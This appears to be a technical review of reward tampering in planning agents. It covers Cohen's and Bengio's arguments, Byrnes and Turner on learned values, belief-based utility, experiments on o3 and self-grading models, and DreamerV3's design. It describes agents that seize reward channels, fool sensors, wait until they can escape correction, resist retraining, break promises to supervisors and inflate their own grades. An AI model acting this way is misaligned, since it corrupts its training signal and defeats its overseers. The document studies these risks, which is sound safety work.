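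In priors like AIXI's, each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. In the example, five extra bits would lower the credence from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent, just below the threshold for 1,000 steps. But each time the agent's horizon doubles, the threshold roughly halves, so the designer would need to add another bit.

A short horizon more directly removes the incentive to run the test. With a credence of 0.1, the agent in the example needs more than 35 steps after the test to make up the reward it gave up. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as his argument predicts. But he warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might find a way to break the clock within an hour and a half. If it could also stop the signal that ends the hour, the designer would have to consider how long it takes to break a clock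 rather than how long it takes to take over the world. He has also proposed sealing the agent in an enclosure with the person who rewards it, and ending its rewards before that person leaves.

Designers can deliberately make the second assumption false. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. In the example, this agent would value control of the signal at 0 as long as the outcome hypothesis remained plausible, so it would keep working. But Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that seek information, unless designers make a special effort to avoid it.

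### Is tampering the correct generalisation?

A planner could also skip the test if it understood its own training well enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI to a bear cub that learns tricks in return for fish. Once grown, the bear realises it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it loses interest in the tricks. An AI that has always earned reward by satisfying requests might notice that a high value appeared in a particular memory location each time. If it knows enough about computers and machine learning, it can predict that writing a high value there itself would also produce reward, although it has never tried.

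Bengio and colleagues classify reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns an aim that fits its training but differs from what the designer wanted. Yet they also argue that tampering is the only correct way to generalise for an agent that maximises reward. Trying to satisfy requests earns reward only when the agent succeeds, while controlling the memory location earns the maximum at every step, even when the request is impossible.

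They expect such an agent to behave well until it can keep control of the channel, because people would stop it if it tampered sooner. Its good record until then would be weak evidence about its aims. This also makes the argument hard to test, since a waiting agent looks the same as one with no interest in tampering. Cohen's version may be easier to check, because an agent that is still unsure has to run an experiment first, which its designers might notice.

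The two arguments are not independent, since Cohen contributed to both and the 2025 paper relies on the 2022 one for its claim that tampering is optimal. That claim is about which policy would earn the most reward. It doesn't show that training will produce an agent that pursues reward, and Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner question whether it will.

### What a planner has learned to value

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers a planner with a learned world model, reward predictor and value function, but no query access. He argues that such a planner generally pursues whatever its learned values are attached to, rather than trying to maximise its reward signal.

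Those attachments come from a simple update rule. When a reward differs from the prediction, the rule might change the value of whatever was active in the world model at the time, such as the sight of a clean floor or the act of sweeping. It does this without checking what caused the reward. If the planner is representing the reward signal at that moment, the signal may get some of the credit, but so will whatever else is active.

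Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak drive for reward from a strong one. An agent with a weak drive prefers more reward if everything else is equal, while an agent with a strong drive cares only about reward. He thinks almost all people have at most something like the weak drive, since they want to feel good but also care about other things. He expects this kind of update rule to produce a weak drive if it produces one at all. He gives three factors that affect whether a drive appears and how strong it is.

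If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal is unlikely to get much of it, because the robot sees the clean floor before the reward number reaches its memory.

The first accurate predictor of reward that a planner learns gets the credit for it, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Once the planner predicts the reward accurately, there is no prediction error left, so the update rule assigns no credit to a predictor discovered later. A child learns that sweets are pleasant and may learn years later that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure, but this doesn't by itself make the child want the brain signals. Psychologists call a related effect in animal learning "blocking".

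A simple reward predictor shows how this works. Let

predicted reward = w_floor × floor + w_signal × signal,

where "floor" is 1 if the floor is clean, "signal" is 1 if the number in memory is high, and both are otherwise 0. After each step, the update rule adds a fraction of the prediction error to the weight of every feature that was present. If the robot learns about floors first, w_floor rises to 1 and the error disappears. When its world model later comes to include the number in memory, w_signal stays at 0. The robot then predicts no reward for overwriting the number while the floor is dirty.

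If both features are present from the start and learn at the same rate, each weight settles at 0.5. The robot then predicts a reward of 1 for a clean floor with the channel intact and 0.5 for overwriting the number. This gives it only a weak drive to tamper, so it will clean if it expects to succeed more than half the time and tamper otherwise.

The order of learning protects the robot only until it first tampers. It then receives a reward of 1 where it predicted 0, and the update rule raises w_signal. The only weights that fit the rewards from both cleaning and tampering are 0 for the floor and 1 for the signal, so with enough data of both kinds, the weak drive toward the signal becomes strong, at least in this simple predictor.

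**Built-in biases.** A learning system may be biased toward giving credit to simple functions of its sensory input rather than to abstract concepts. Byrnes bases this idea on parts of the brain and says he is still unsure how it works. Such a bias might make the cleaning robot less likely to desire a number in memory, which is fairly abstract for it to represent. But it could also lead the robot to value the picture of a clean floor over the clean floor itself, which would give it an incentive to cover its lens.

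Because of these uncertainties, Byrnes doesn't predict that the drive will be absent. He thinks a robot that a person controls with a reward button might or might not want to take the button, and he still considers the design a bad idea. He suggests finding the reward signal inside the agent's world model and fixing its value at neutral, though he doesn't say how.

An agent without a drive for reward would not necessarily be safe either. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the update rule by default if it understands that the rule could change what it values, just as a considering planner protects its reward function. Byrnes's agent might want control of the reward channel, as Cohen's does, but to stop learning from it rather than to receive more reward.

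### Does Turner's argument apply to planners?

Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward in training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that this can happen without the network representing reward, let alone wanting it. One of the Hear This Idea interviewers compares this to dog breeding. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that does best at a task, later generations will be good at it, but none of the dogs needs to know about the selection or want a treat.

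Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which nothing in the code searches for high reward. A planner's code does search for plans with high predicted reward, so part of Turner's argument doesn't carry over. But the planner's learned prediction of reward may still depend on whether the floors are clean rather than on numbers in memory. Byrnes notes that most of the earlier debate concerned agents without a world model, and argues only that even a planner can pursue something other than its reward.

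Cohen replies that part of the disagreement is about words. Where Turner might say that a program just wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning and has an enormous bias towards that belief. He prefers his description because it prompts the designer to ask where the bias comes from and whether it will last.

Cohen's main reply concerns agents that must discover new goals. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. A personal assistant might treat "perfect, that's great" in the same way. Such an observation always has a physical source, and a capable agent can interfere with that source, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

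Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people aim to do so. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a world model can simulate new situations in advance and train the policy to do well in them.

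This last reply seems weaker for a planner that has never tampered. Imagined training helps if the algorithm can score the imagined situations correctly. The planner's world model may predict exactly what happens when the robot overwrites its memory, but the score comes from a reward predictor with no data on such cases. If the predictor gives the plan a reward of 0, imagining it repeatedly will only teach the policy to avoid it.

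### Open hypotheses or fixed values

The two sides disagree about what counts as the agent's goal. Cohen's agent aims at future reward, whatever turns out to determine it. It treats "reward comes from clean floors" as a belief that might be wrong, and it will give up some reward to test it. The planner that Byrnes describes acts on what training has already led it to value, which is clean floors. It may know that overwriting its memory would produce a high number, but it doesn't value that number.

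In the 1,000-step example, Cohen's agent assigns the test an expected gain of about 20. A planner with fixed values compares only 0.8 for a step of cleaning with 0 for a step of tampering. If it foresees that the test would change its values, it even has a reason to avoid the test, because it would clean less afterwards.

A planner between these two designs might aim at received reward but use a single predictor that averages over the hypotheses. It would score the test at 0.1 and honest work at 0.8, and would keep working unless it could also predict how the test's result would improve its later choices. Cohen's argument therefore requires an agent that both is unsure about reward and plans around what it might learn.

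Which description fits better probably depends on the job. A robot that cleans the same rooms for years can do well with fixed values. An agent that must keep working out what new users want benefits more from keeping its hypotheses open, and Cohen's argument is most convincing for such agents.

### Evidence from trained language models

Some experiments have examined whether training makes language models aim at their reward. Each of these models is a single network that produces text, not a planner with a separate world model, and reinforcement learning adjusts it directly. The experiments can therefore show whether training on reward can make a model aim at reward, but not whether a planner would find a test worthwhile.

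Africa and Ting had models grade their own answers, which made tampering possible from the first round of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds under each condition, including a control condition without self-grading. On the summarising task, when Llama's own grades determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

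Mistral inflated its grades on single-digit arithmetic too, but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right. A model can therefore inflate its grades and still do the task, as an agent with a weak drive for reward would. However, the training reinforced high grades directly, so the models could learn to give them without any concept of reward. The result resembles a planner with tampered data more than one without any.

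A study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI is closer to the question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and in a shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They faced the same identification problem as in the cleaning robot example. As long as the grader, the program that scores a model's answers, rewards what users want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves like one that aims to satisfy users. The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

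They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They then made pairs of copies and trained each copy on invented news articles, memos and papers, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain way of writing Python code and users favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed this. The measure was

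gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it) − (rate of the style when users favour it).

A copy that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated this with three features of coding style and with other parties in place of the users, including OpenAI's leadership. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

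They also made honesty conflict with finishing the task by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it was also larger for the late version in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

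The method has some weaknesses. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the growth during training was smaller and the evidence mixed. When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They think that model's training was at fault, not the measurement. Their definition of reward-seeking also covers models that want the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

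The models gave the grader what they thought it rewarded and left the grader itself alone, so they were not tampering. Still, the late version's behavior depended heavily on a belief about reward, which is hard to explain if training had attached its values only to things like working code and kept promises. Cohen would expect this dependence in an agent that treats its goal as something to find out. It is also consistent with Byrnes's account, because training could have attached value to the grader's approval itself if that approval best predicted reward across many tasks.

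Varied training may favour reward-seeking. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind earns reward in about 1 per cent of episodes, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, reward-seeking reasoning in this model dominates by the end of training, even if it is rare at first.

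A strategy has to appear before training can reinforce it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads according to how strongly it is correlated with reproductive success, replaced here by reward. In a small simulation, reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but some actions also had an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

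Training might, as a by-product, make a model more likely to aim at the reward signal, but only if the model already sometimes reasons about that signal. A planner could think of tampering earlier, because it can imagine tampering without having done it. Whether it then tampers depends on how much reward its reward predictor predicts for a situation that is missing from its data.

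## Can scoring beliefs instead of observations stop a planner from fooling its sensors?

A planner that scores futures with its current reward function gains nothing by editing that function. But if the function uses camera images, the planner can still gain by changing what the camera shows. Hibbard proposes computing utility from what the agent has inferred about the world, since an agent that covers its own lens will usually know that it has. Everitt and Hutter found that this removes the incentive for input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard to arrange.

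### Pictures on the lens

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, which contains one diamond and one rock. The agent sees only the four squares above it and to its right. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds that the latest observation shows in the goal area. Two tiles let the agent alter its view. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the visible squares, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes work like pictures taped to a camera lens, so they stay in view wherever the agent goes. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

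The agent gets the most reward by visiting the first tile until all four squares show a diamond and then walking to the goal area, which it can do without moving the real diamond.

Scoring by the present reward function doesn't help here. If C stands for the condition of the lens and O for the observation, the agent can raise its next reward along the path

A_1 → C_2 → O_2 → R_2.

Altering the lens doesn't change the reward function. The planner predicts the image it would see through the altered lens, and its present reward function counts the fake diamonds in that image. Everitt and Hutter's Claim 6 is that a standard planner may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. A planner that scores futures with its present reward function can raise its score in the same way.

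A designer usually can't hold the camera fixed in the same way, because the planner can't query the function that turns the world into a picture.

Everitt and Hutter count a change in how an agent's observations relate to the world as input tampering only if it takes that relationship outside the range the designer intended. This excludes harmless changes, such as those that occur when the agent turns its head. They define the relationship in terms of the features that matter for the task, such as the position of the diamond. A photograph held up to the camera lens therefore counts as tampering because it breaks the link between the picture and the diamond, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. People do something similar when they put on a virtual-reality headset to feel that they are somewhere more interesting.

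### Scoring the whole history

One response is to let the reward function see more than the latest picture. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. He proposed agents that apply a utility function U to the whole record of their actions and observations. Such an agent, called an observation-utility maximiser, picks the actions for which

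Σ P(history) × U(history)

is highest, where the sum is over all the histories that might follow. No reward arrives from outside, so there is no incoming number to overwrite. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) remarks that an advanced reinforcement learner works against every measure meant to stop it from wireheading, and that the problem vanishes with the move to observation-utility agents.

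This removes the incentive to overwrite the reward, but the agent may still tape pictures to its lens, depending on U. If U counts the diamonds in the last picture, the agent will still use the fake pictures. If U depends on the earlier moves, it can give a low score to any history in which the agent stepped on the special tile.

Everitt and Hutter's Claim 7 is that a history-based reward function without the input-tampering problem exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. To construct one, take that policy and call it π. Because π is deterministic, it picks exactly one action after each history, so the record shows whether the agent has followed it. The reward function is then

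R(history) = 1 if every action so far is the one π would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.

In the grid, π could be to step up once, step right once, and then stop. An agent that goes to the special tile instead gets no reward from its first wrong move onward, whatever its camera shows.

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that this function has little practical use, since a designer who already had π could install it directly. The construction would work equally well for a harmful policy, so it shows only that a long enough record can support any behaviour the designer wants. The designer needs a function that detects when the task is complete and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of completing it. For the grid, the designer could write a program that uses the recorded moves to work out which squares have fakes over them and ignores those squares, but that program would already be a small,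 handwritten world model.

The claim also doesn't apply when no policy reliably fetches the diamond, which may happen if the agent's observations never indicate where it is. A history-based function can't prevent its own replacement, because it no longer determines the reward afterward. Everitt and Hutter therefore combine it with scoring by the present function.

A designer who can't write U by hand might have the agent learn it. Dewey's agents can do this, but they start from a prior over utility functions that people have specified, and don't treat U as a black box whose output they try to predict. *Embedded Agency* warns that learning brings other problems. If a drug could make people's preferences easier to satisfy, an agent that learns its utility function from people might want to give them the drug.

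### Hibbard's two-step utility

Hibbard has the agent's own world model interpret the history. He uses his own motives as an example. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief rather than by what he can currently see. Watching a film doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

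The method has two steps, with some preparation between them. First, the agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h:

λ(h) = the q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce these observations in response to these actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior ρ(q) favours short programs. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

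The designer can't refer to this program's variables in advance, because the agent hasn't learned the program yet. So the utility function starts out as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and an algorithm matches the description to something in the learned model. Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a separate training objective that rewards it for learning.

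In the second step, the agent computes utility from the hidden states of the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states, and u_q is the designer's utility function after the matching. Suppose the agent in the grid has taped four fake diamonds to its lens and left the real one alone. Its model might assign a probability of 0.01 to a diamond being in the goal area. If a diamond there is worth 1, the history scores 0.01, regardless of how many diamonds the picture shows.

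The history has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because four taped diamonds might look just like four real ones in an observation. The model can distinguish them because the history records the visit to the special tile, and the model has learned what happens after such a visit.

### An agent that can overwrite its sensor

The simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples has a hidden variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. A sensor reports s, but the agent can override the sensor and make it report anything, so the override acts as a miniature delusion box. At each step the agent guesses the next value. Its utility is 1 when the guess matches "the environment variable that is observed" and 0 when it doesn't.

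While it is learning, the agent overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, and the sensor returns to its earlier value. The sensor's reading can't have stored that value, since the agent had overwritten it. The agent therefore infers that a separate variable lies behind the sensor, and the designer's description applies to that variable.

If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the other. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it always overrides the sensor, it never learns s and guesses correctly only half the time. An agent whose utility depended on the sensor's reading could make the sensor repeat each guess, so it would always score 1.

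| Utility depends on | Sensor left alone | Sensor always overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The inferred variable | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The result depends on which variable the description is matched to. "The environment variable that is observed" could plausibly mean the sensor's reading, and an agent that interpreted it that way would override the sensor. Hibbard assumes a suitable matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one in detail, so the example omits what is probably the hardest part of the problem.

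This example also shows only a limited incentive to observe accurately. Once the agent has seen a new value of s, it knows the next three, so it could override the sensor on those three steps and still average 0.875. Hibbard's other example gives a stronger incentive, because one hidden variable has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its usual pattern at any step, and missing a single observation makes the agent slightly less accurate. He accepts that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing. It wouldn't gain from false observations either.

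Hibbard presents these as examples, not as a proof for a broad class of agents. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the method needs an accurate model, but that a bad model would cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. This is true, but errors about tampering may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests, because a planner searches for whatever its model rates highly. If the model wrongly treats one kind of taped picture as a real diamond, the search is likely to find that picture, whereas an agent has no particular reason to look for pistols.

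In 2016, Everitt and Hutter also pointed out that a utility function over states can favour self-delusion, because the condition of the sensors is part of the state. For example, an agent that learns its utility function from a set of candidates might settle on one that gives a high value to any state with a covered lens. One could admit only candidates that ignore the condition of the sensors, but in a learned model with opaque states, it may be hard or impossible to tell which states involve a false reading.

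### When the world model changes

Everitt and Hutter restate Hibbard's idea in terms of belief states. Their world model, which they call a predictive model, summarises the history in a belief state B, and the reward function takes B as its input. B might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The planner scores a policy π by

V^π = E[ R(B_{t+1}; θ_t) + … + R(B_m; θ_t) | b_t, π ],

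where θ_t is the present reward function, b_t is the present belief state, and the present world model predicts the later ones. The observations still matter, but only because they keep the beliefs in touch with the world.

A reward function that reads belief states depends on how the world model encodes them, and further training can change the encoding. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

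Suppose state 1 means the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward is the first number in the agent's belief. Under the first model, the agent's belief earns 0.9, and the agent does best by making sure the diamond is there. Under the second model, produced by retraining, the same belief earns 0.1. If the agent takes the diamond out and is certain of this, its belief becomes (1, 0) and earns 1. The agent therefore removes the diamond, even though the reward function and the grid are the same as before retraining.

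This is time-inconsistency again, caused this time by the world model. A considering planner foresees that its later self will choose actions with a different model. Its present action can affect its reward along the path

A_1 → M_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3,

where M_2 is the world model at the next step and the planner computes B_3 with the model it has now. Claim 8 is that such a planner may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. In the example, the planner expects its later self to remove the diamond, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining. It could also protect its objective by making sure that the reward function changes along with the model, for instance so that it reads the second number instead of the first.

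The incentive to preserve the model conflicts with a planner's usual need to keep learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar conflict, in which an agent may rewrite its own definition to remove updates to its utility function because those updates would lower its present utility.

An ignoring planner assumes that it will make all its later decisions with its present world model. Everitt and Hutter add a second assumption, that its later selves won't use changes in their world models as evidence about the world. Without this second assumption, the planner might want to influence a later model in order to learn something from it. With both assumptions, no path runs from an action through a future world model to a reward, so Everitt and Hutter conclude in Claim 9 that the planner has no instrumental goal to influence its world model.

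Claims 8 and 9 both assume that the reward function is fixed and that the world model is private in the same sense that the reward function was private in the earlier claims.

By Claim 9, the ignoring planner has no incentive to block retraining, but retraining can still cause the reward function to misread the planner's beliefs. The planner would accept the new model and then take the diamond out of the goal area. After every model update, the designer would have to check that the reward function still reads the beliefs as intended. For an agent that learns continually, this might mean retraining the reward function alongside the model.

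### Can a reward program read beliefs correctly?

Everitt and Hutter conclude from Claim 9 that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, provided that the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. If that inference is wrong for some belief states, the agent may be able to get reward by entering them. They are fairly hopeful because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable as long as the agent does not modify its world model, so the beliefs can be interpreted, at least in principle.

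When the beliefs are the internal state of a neural network, the designer will probably have to train the reading program from examples. Suppose people look at thousands of camera pictures and mark whether the diamond is in the goal area, and the program learns to give the same answers from the belief states. As with the clean floor and the picture of one, at least two rules would fit these examples perfectly:

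- The diamond is in the goal area.
- A person looking at the picture would think that the diamond is in the goal area.

The world model may well represent both facts, since it has to predict pictures. If the program has learned the second rule, a planner can earn reward by taping fakes to the lens even when its world model represents them as fakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, analysed a closely related problem, that of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly. An evaluator rewards each answer that the evaluator thinks is correct. The alternative to an honest agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. They proved two results:

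- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that has no preference between agents that do equally well on the training data.

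These theorems are about an agent that answers questions, so they don't apply directly to a separate program that reads the agent's belief state. But the same ambiguity arises for that program, even with perfect labels. The second theorem also shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is.

A designer could reduce the ambiguity by taping pictures to the lens and labelling those cases with the diamond's real position. But this helps only with tricks the designer thought of, and the theorem requires just one situation outside the training data in which the evaluator would be wrong. The theorem applies to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that uses interpretability (examining a network's internal workings), and a program that reads beliefs would be one way to use it.

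They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A learned model may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "clean", in which case the developers' description wouldn't refer to anything in the model.

### Facts that no observation would reveal

Even a perfect reading program can find only what the belief state contains. A belief state is just a convenient summary of past actions and observations, so it can't hold information that was never in them. As Everitt and Hutter point out, a history-based reward function could therefore capture any task that a belief-based one can.

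It may also leave out things that the history did contain. If the designer trains the world model only to predict observations, training pushes it to keep track of a fact only if some possible future observation depends on that fact. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes litter down a grate where no camera will ever see it. The history shows that the litter went into the grate, but every later picture will be the same whether or not the litter is still there. The model can therefore lose track of the litter without its predictions getting worse.

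The rocks-and-diamonds grid avoids this problem because the agent can clear its lens. It starts with an accurate view, and even when fakes cover all four squares, it may later remove them and see where the diamond is. The model therefore has to store the diamond's position to predict what the agent would see. Everitt and Hutter conclude that some belief-based reward function would encourage the intended behaviour in this grid.

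If the fakes were permanent, this reason would disappear. With all four squares covered for good,

P(future pictures | diamond in the goal area) = P(future pictures | diamond elsewhere),

and the model could give both cases the same belief state. The reward function would then have to give them the same reward. If that reward were high, the agent would have a reason to cover its lens permanently.

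Everitt and Hutter suggest giving reward only when the belief state makes it clear that the task is complete. This gives the agent a reason to keep its lens clean and check its work, because it gets no reward while it is uncertain. Occasional inspections with a second camera could also help, since the model would then have to predict what they will show. But the agent must not be able to deceive the second camera too, and the reward function must still distinguish a belief that the task is complete from a belief that it merely looks complete. In a later test, in which an agent had to water tomatoes and could make dry ones look watered, the defence also needed a model that was not deceived.

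## Which parts of Dreamer-style agents invite or block tampering?

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model and train a policy inside it. DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor on the rewards it receives while acting, so tampered rewards would probably teach it to tamper. Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings of human players, which keeps its own tampering out of its training data. Neither paper's main text discusses tampering, and no published experiment seems to have given a Dreamer agent access to its own reward channel. Most conclusions about Dreamer and tampering are therefore inferences from how the algorithms work.

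### How DreamerV3 plans

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent with three neural networks called the world model, the critic and the actor. All three train on replayed experience while the agent acts. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

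The world model has six parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Compresses the current observation x into a code z |
| Sequence model | Updates a memory h from the previous memory, code and action |
| Dynamics predictor | Guesses the current code from the memory alone |
| Decoder | Reconstructs the observation from h and z |
| Reward head | Predicts the reward from h and z |
| Continuation head | Predicts from h and z whether the episode goes on |

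The memory and the code together form the latent state s, which serves as the agent's belief state. Training minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep,

L_pred = −ln p(x | s) − ln p(r | s) − ln p(c | s).

L_pred is low when the decoder, reward head and continuation head assign high probability to the observation x, reward r and continuation flag c in the replay buffer. L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to predict the encoder's codes, and L_rep makes those codes easier to predict. An imagined rollout has no observations to encode, so it uses the predicted codes instead.

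Each rollout starts from a replayed state and lasts 16 steps. The actor chooses the actions, the reward head supplies the rewards, and the critic estimates the reward beyond the last step. Training then makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated.

DreamerV3 plans only during training. When it acts, it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* calls this approach background planning and contrasts it with PlaNet, the agent Dreamer was based on, which planned while acting. A DreamerV3 agent can't work out a tampering plan while acting, so training must already have made the actor likely to carry one out.

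### The reward head and the replay buffer

The term −ln p(r | s) trains the reward head to predict whatever reward is in the buffer, tampered or not. Everitt and Hutter made this argument about learned reward predictors in general before DreamerV3 existed, and gave Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world-model agent as an example. Applying the argument to DreamerV3 is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because its reward head learns about reward only from the buffer.

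Some of the techniques that make DreamerV3 robust would also help it learn from extreme tampered rewards. The reward head assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values ranging from about -485 million to 485 million, and Hafner and colleagues designed it so that large rewards don't produce large, destabilising updates. They also don't clip large rewards, and clipping would have limited the gain from tampering.

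The actor's update divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that range is smaller. Suppose that ordinary returns differ by at most 1, and that 2 per cent of imagined returns are about 100 because they include tampering. These outliers lie above the 95th percentile, so the divisor stays at 1. Until the critic learns to predict the high returns, each one changes the actor up to 100 times as strongly as an ordinary success. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to keep rare outliers from shrinking every other return. The rule's effect on tampering is inferred from the formula.

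The reward head can also miss rewards. *DreamSmooth* (2023) found that in Crafter, a simple survival game, it failed to predict most of the sparse rewards at the moment they arrived. Training on rewards smoothed over neighbouring steps improved the predictions for 15 of 19 achievements. The reward head might therefore fail to learn a single brief tampered reward, whereas flipping a switch that raises every later reward would give it many examples to learn from. Smoothing would probably make the brief reward easier to learn.

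Tampered rewards can also influence the agent through the critic. DreamerV3 trains its critic mainly on imagined rollouts, but also on the actual rewards in the buffer, with a weight of 0.3. Hafner and colleagues added this for tasks whose rewards are hard to predict. A tampered reward that the reward head fails to predict could therefore still raise the critic's estimates for the states that led to it.

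A designer might try to catch tampering by comparing predicted rewards with received ones. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) makes this comparison for a fully trained DreamerV3 agent, averaging the absolute difference over 16 predicted steps. Such a monitor would probably flag the first use of the rock switch, when a reward of 10 arrives in place of the predicted −1. But if the agent is still training, its reward head will soon predict the 10, and the difference will disappear.

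### What the latent state holds

The decoder can use only what is in the latent state, so, as *MuDreamer* (2024) notes, all information about the observations has to pass through that state. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the representations, and found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

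The decoder probably helps a designer who wants to score beliefs instead of observations. The latent state should record where the litter is even if litter has never affected the reward, so a separate program could learn to extract that location. But the decoder must also reproduce everything else in view, such as the rock switch, a score display or a photograph taped over part of the lens. The reward head uses the same latent state, so it can learn to associate high reward with any of these.

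A model trained only to predict observations might leave a small switch out of its latent state because the switch takes up few pixels, or lose track of it once it goes out of view. In DreamerV3, the reward loss also shapes the latent state. If the switch's position explains the rewards in the buffer, this loss trains the model to keep that position in the latent state, even after the switch goes out of view. This is inferred from the loss, and no one seems to have looked for such information in a trained Dreamer agent.

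Several later variants change how reward and the latent state are connected:

- *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) detaches the reward predictor, so its errors no longer alter the world model. The predictor still learns from task reward, so it could learn to use a switch that the decoder had already made the latent state record.
- *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts latent information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward, then predicts reward only from the relevant groups. This is unlikely to hide the rock switch from the predictor, because a switch that the agent can flip and that changes its reward is both controllable and relevant.
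- *Perception into Imagination* (2026) gives the reward head explicit facts about the state as well as neural features. A designer could restrict the facts to the task, but the switch might still appear in the neural features.

Their aim is better learning, and the remarks about tampering are inferences from the designs.

### Why present scores are not enough

In a DreamerV3 rollout, the current actor chooses every action and the current reward head scores every state. The rollout doesn't simulate further training, so the agent can't foresee that tampering would change its reward head, critic or actor. Like the ignoring planner, it plans as though its policy and objective will stay the same.

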